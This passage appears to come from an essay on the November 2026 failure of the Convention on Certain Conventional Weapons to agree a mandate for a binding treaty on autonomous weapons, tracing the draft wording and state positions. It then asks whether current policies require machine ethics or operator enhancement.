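International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. A group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

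Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last days. Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of the outcome:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
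- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were discussing whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
- Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had disappeared.

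The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting negotiations on one or being open to them.

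Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". This is partly justified, because the experts' previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Løvold is right that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over whether the instrument becomes binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued for human control at the UN Security Council.

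The experts' 2025 draft, which Wood cites, refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and would require a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. In September 2026, however, the group adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down.

States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. It might still influence other states. The United States never joined the mine ban but followed much of it for years.

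### Do these texts require machine ethics or enhancement?

None of these policies and drafts requires a weapon to have ethical competences. The Senate provisions come closest, since they would require systems to comply with international law and the rules of engagement. Engineers could try to meet that requirement with something like Arkin's ethical governor, whose written rules would also make it easier to record why the weapon chose a target. But a commander could also meet it with a much simpler weapon by using it only where its targets are easy to recognise.

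They also do not require drugs, brain stimulation or brain–computer interfaces for operators. The American directive does require training and displays that operators can understand, which are the most ordinary parts of the human-centred proposal. The British and NATO documents on human enhancement are separate policy and do not make enhancement a condition for using autonomous weapons.

The directive also does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of weapons per operator, and neither rule is among the Senate provisions that the Arms Control Association lists. A pilot with full training, a clear display and a working stop button could therefore still have only 24 seconds to decide about the man beside the pickup truck.
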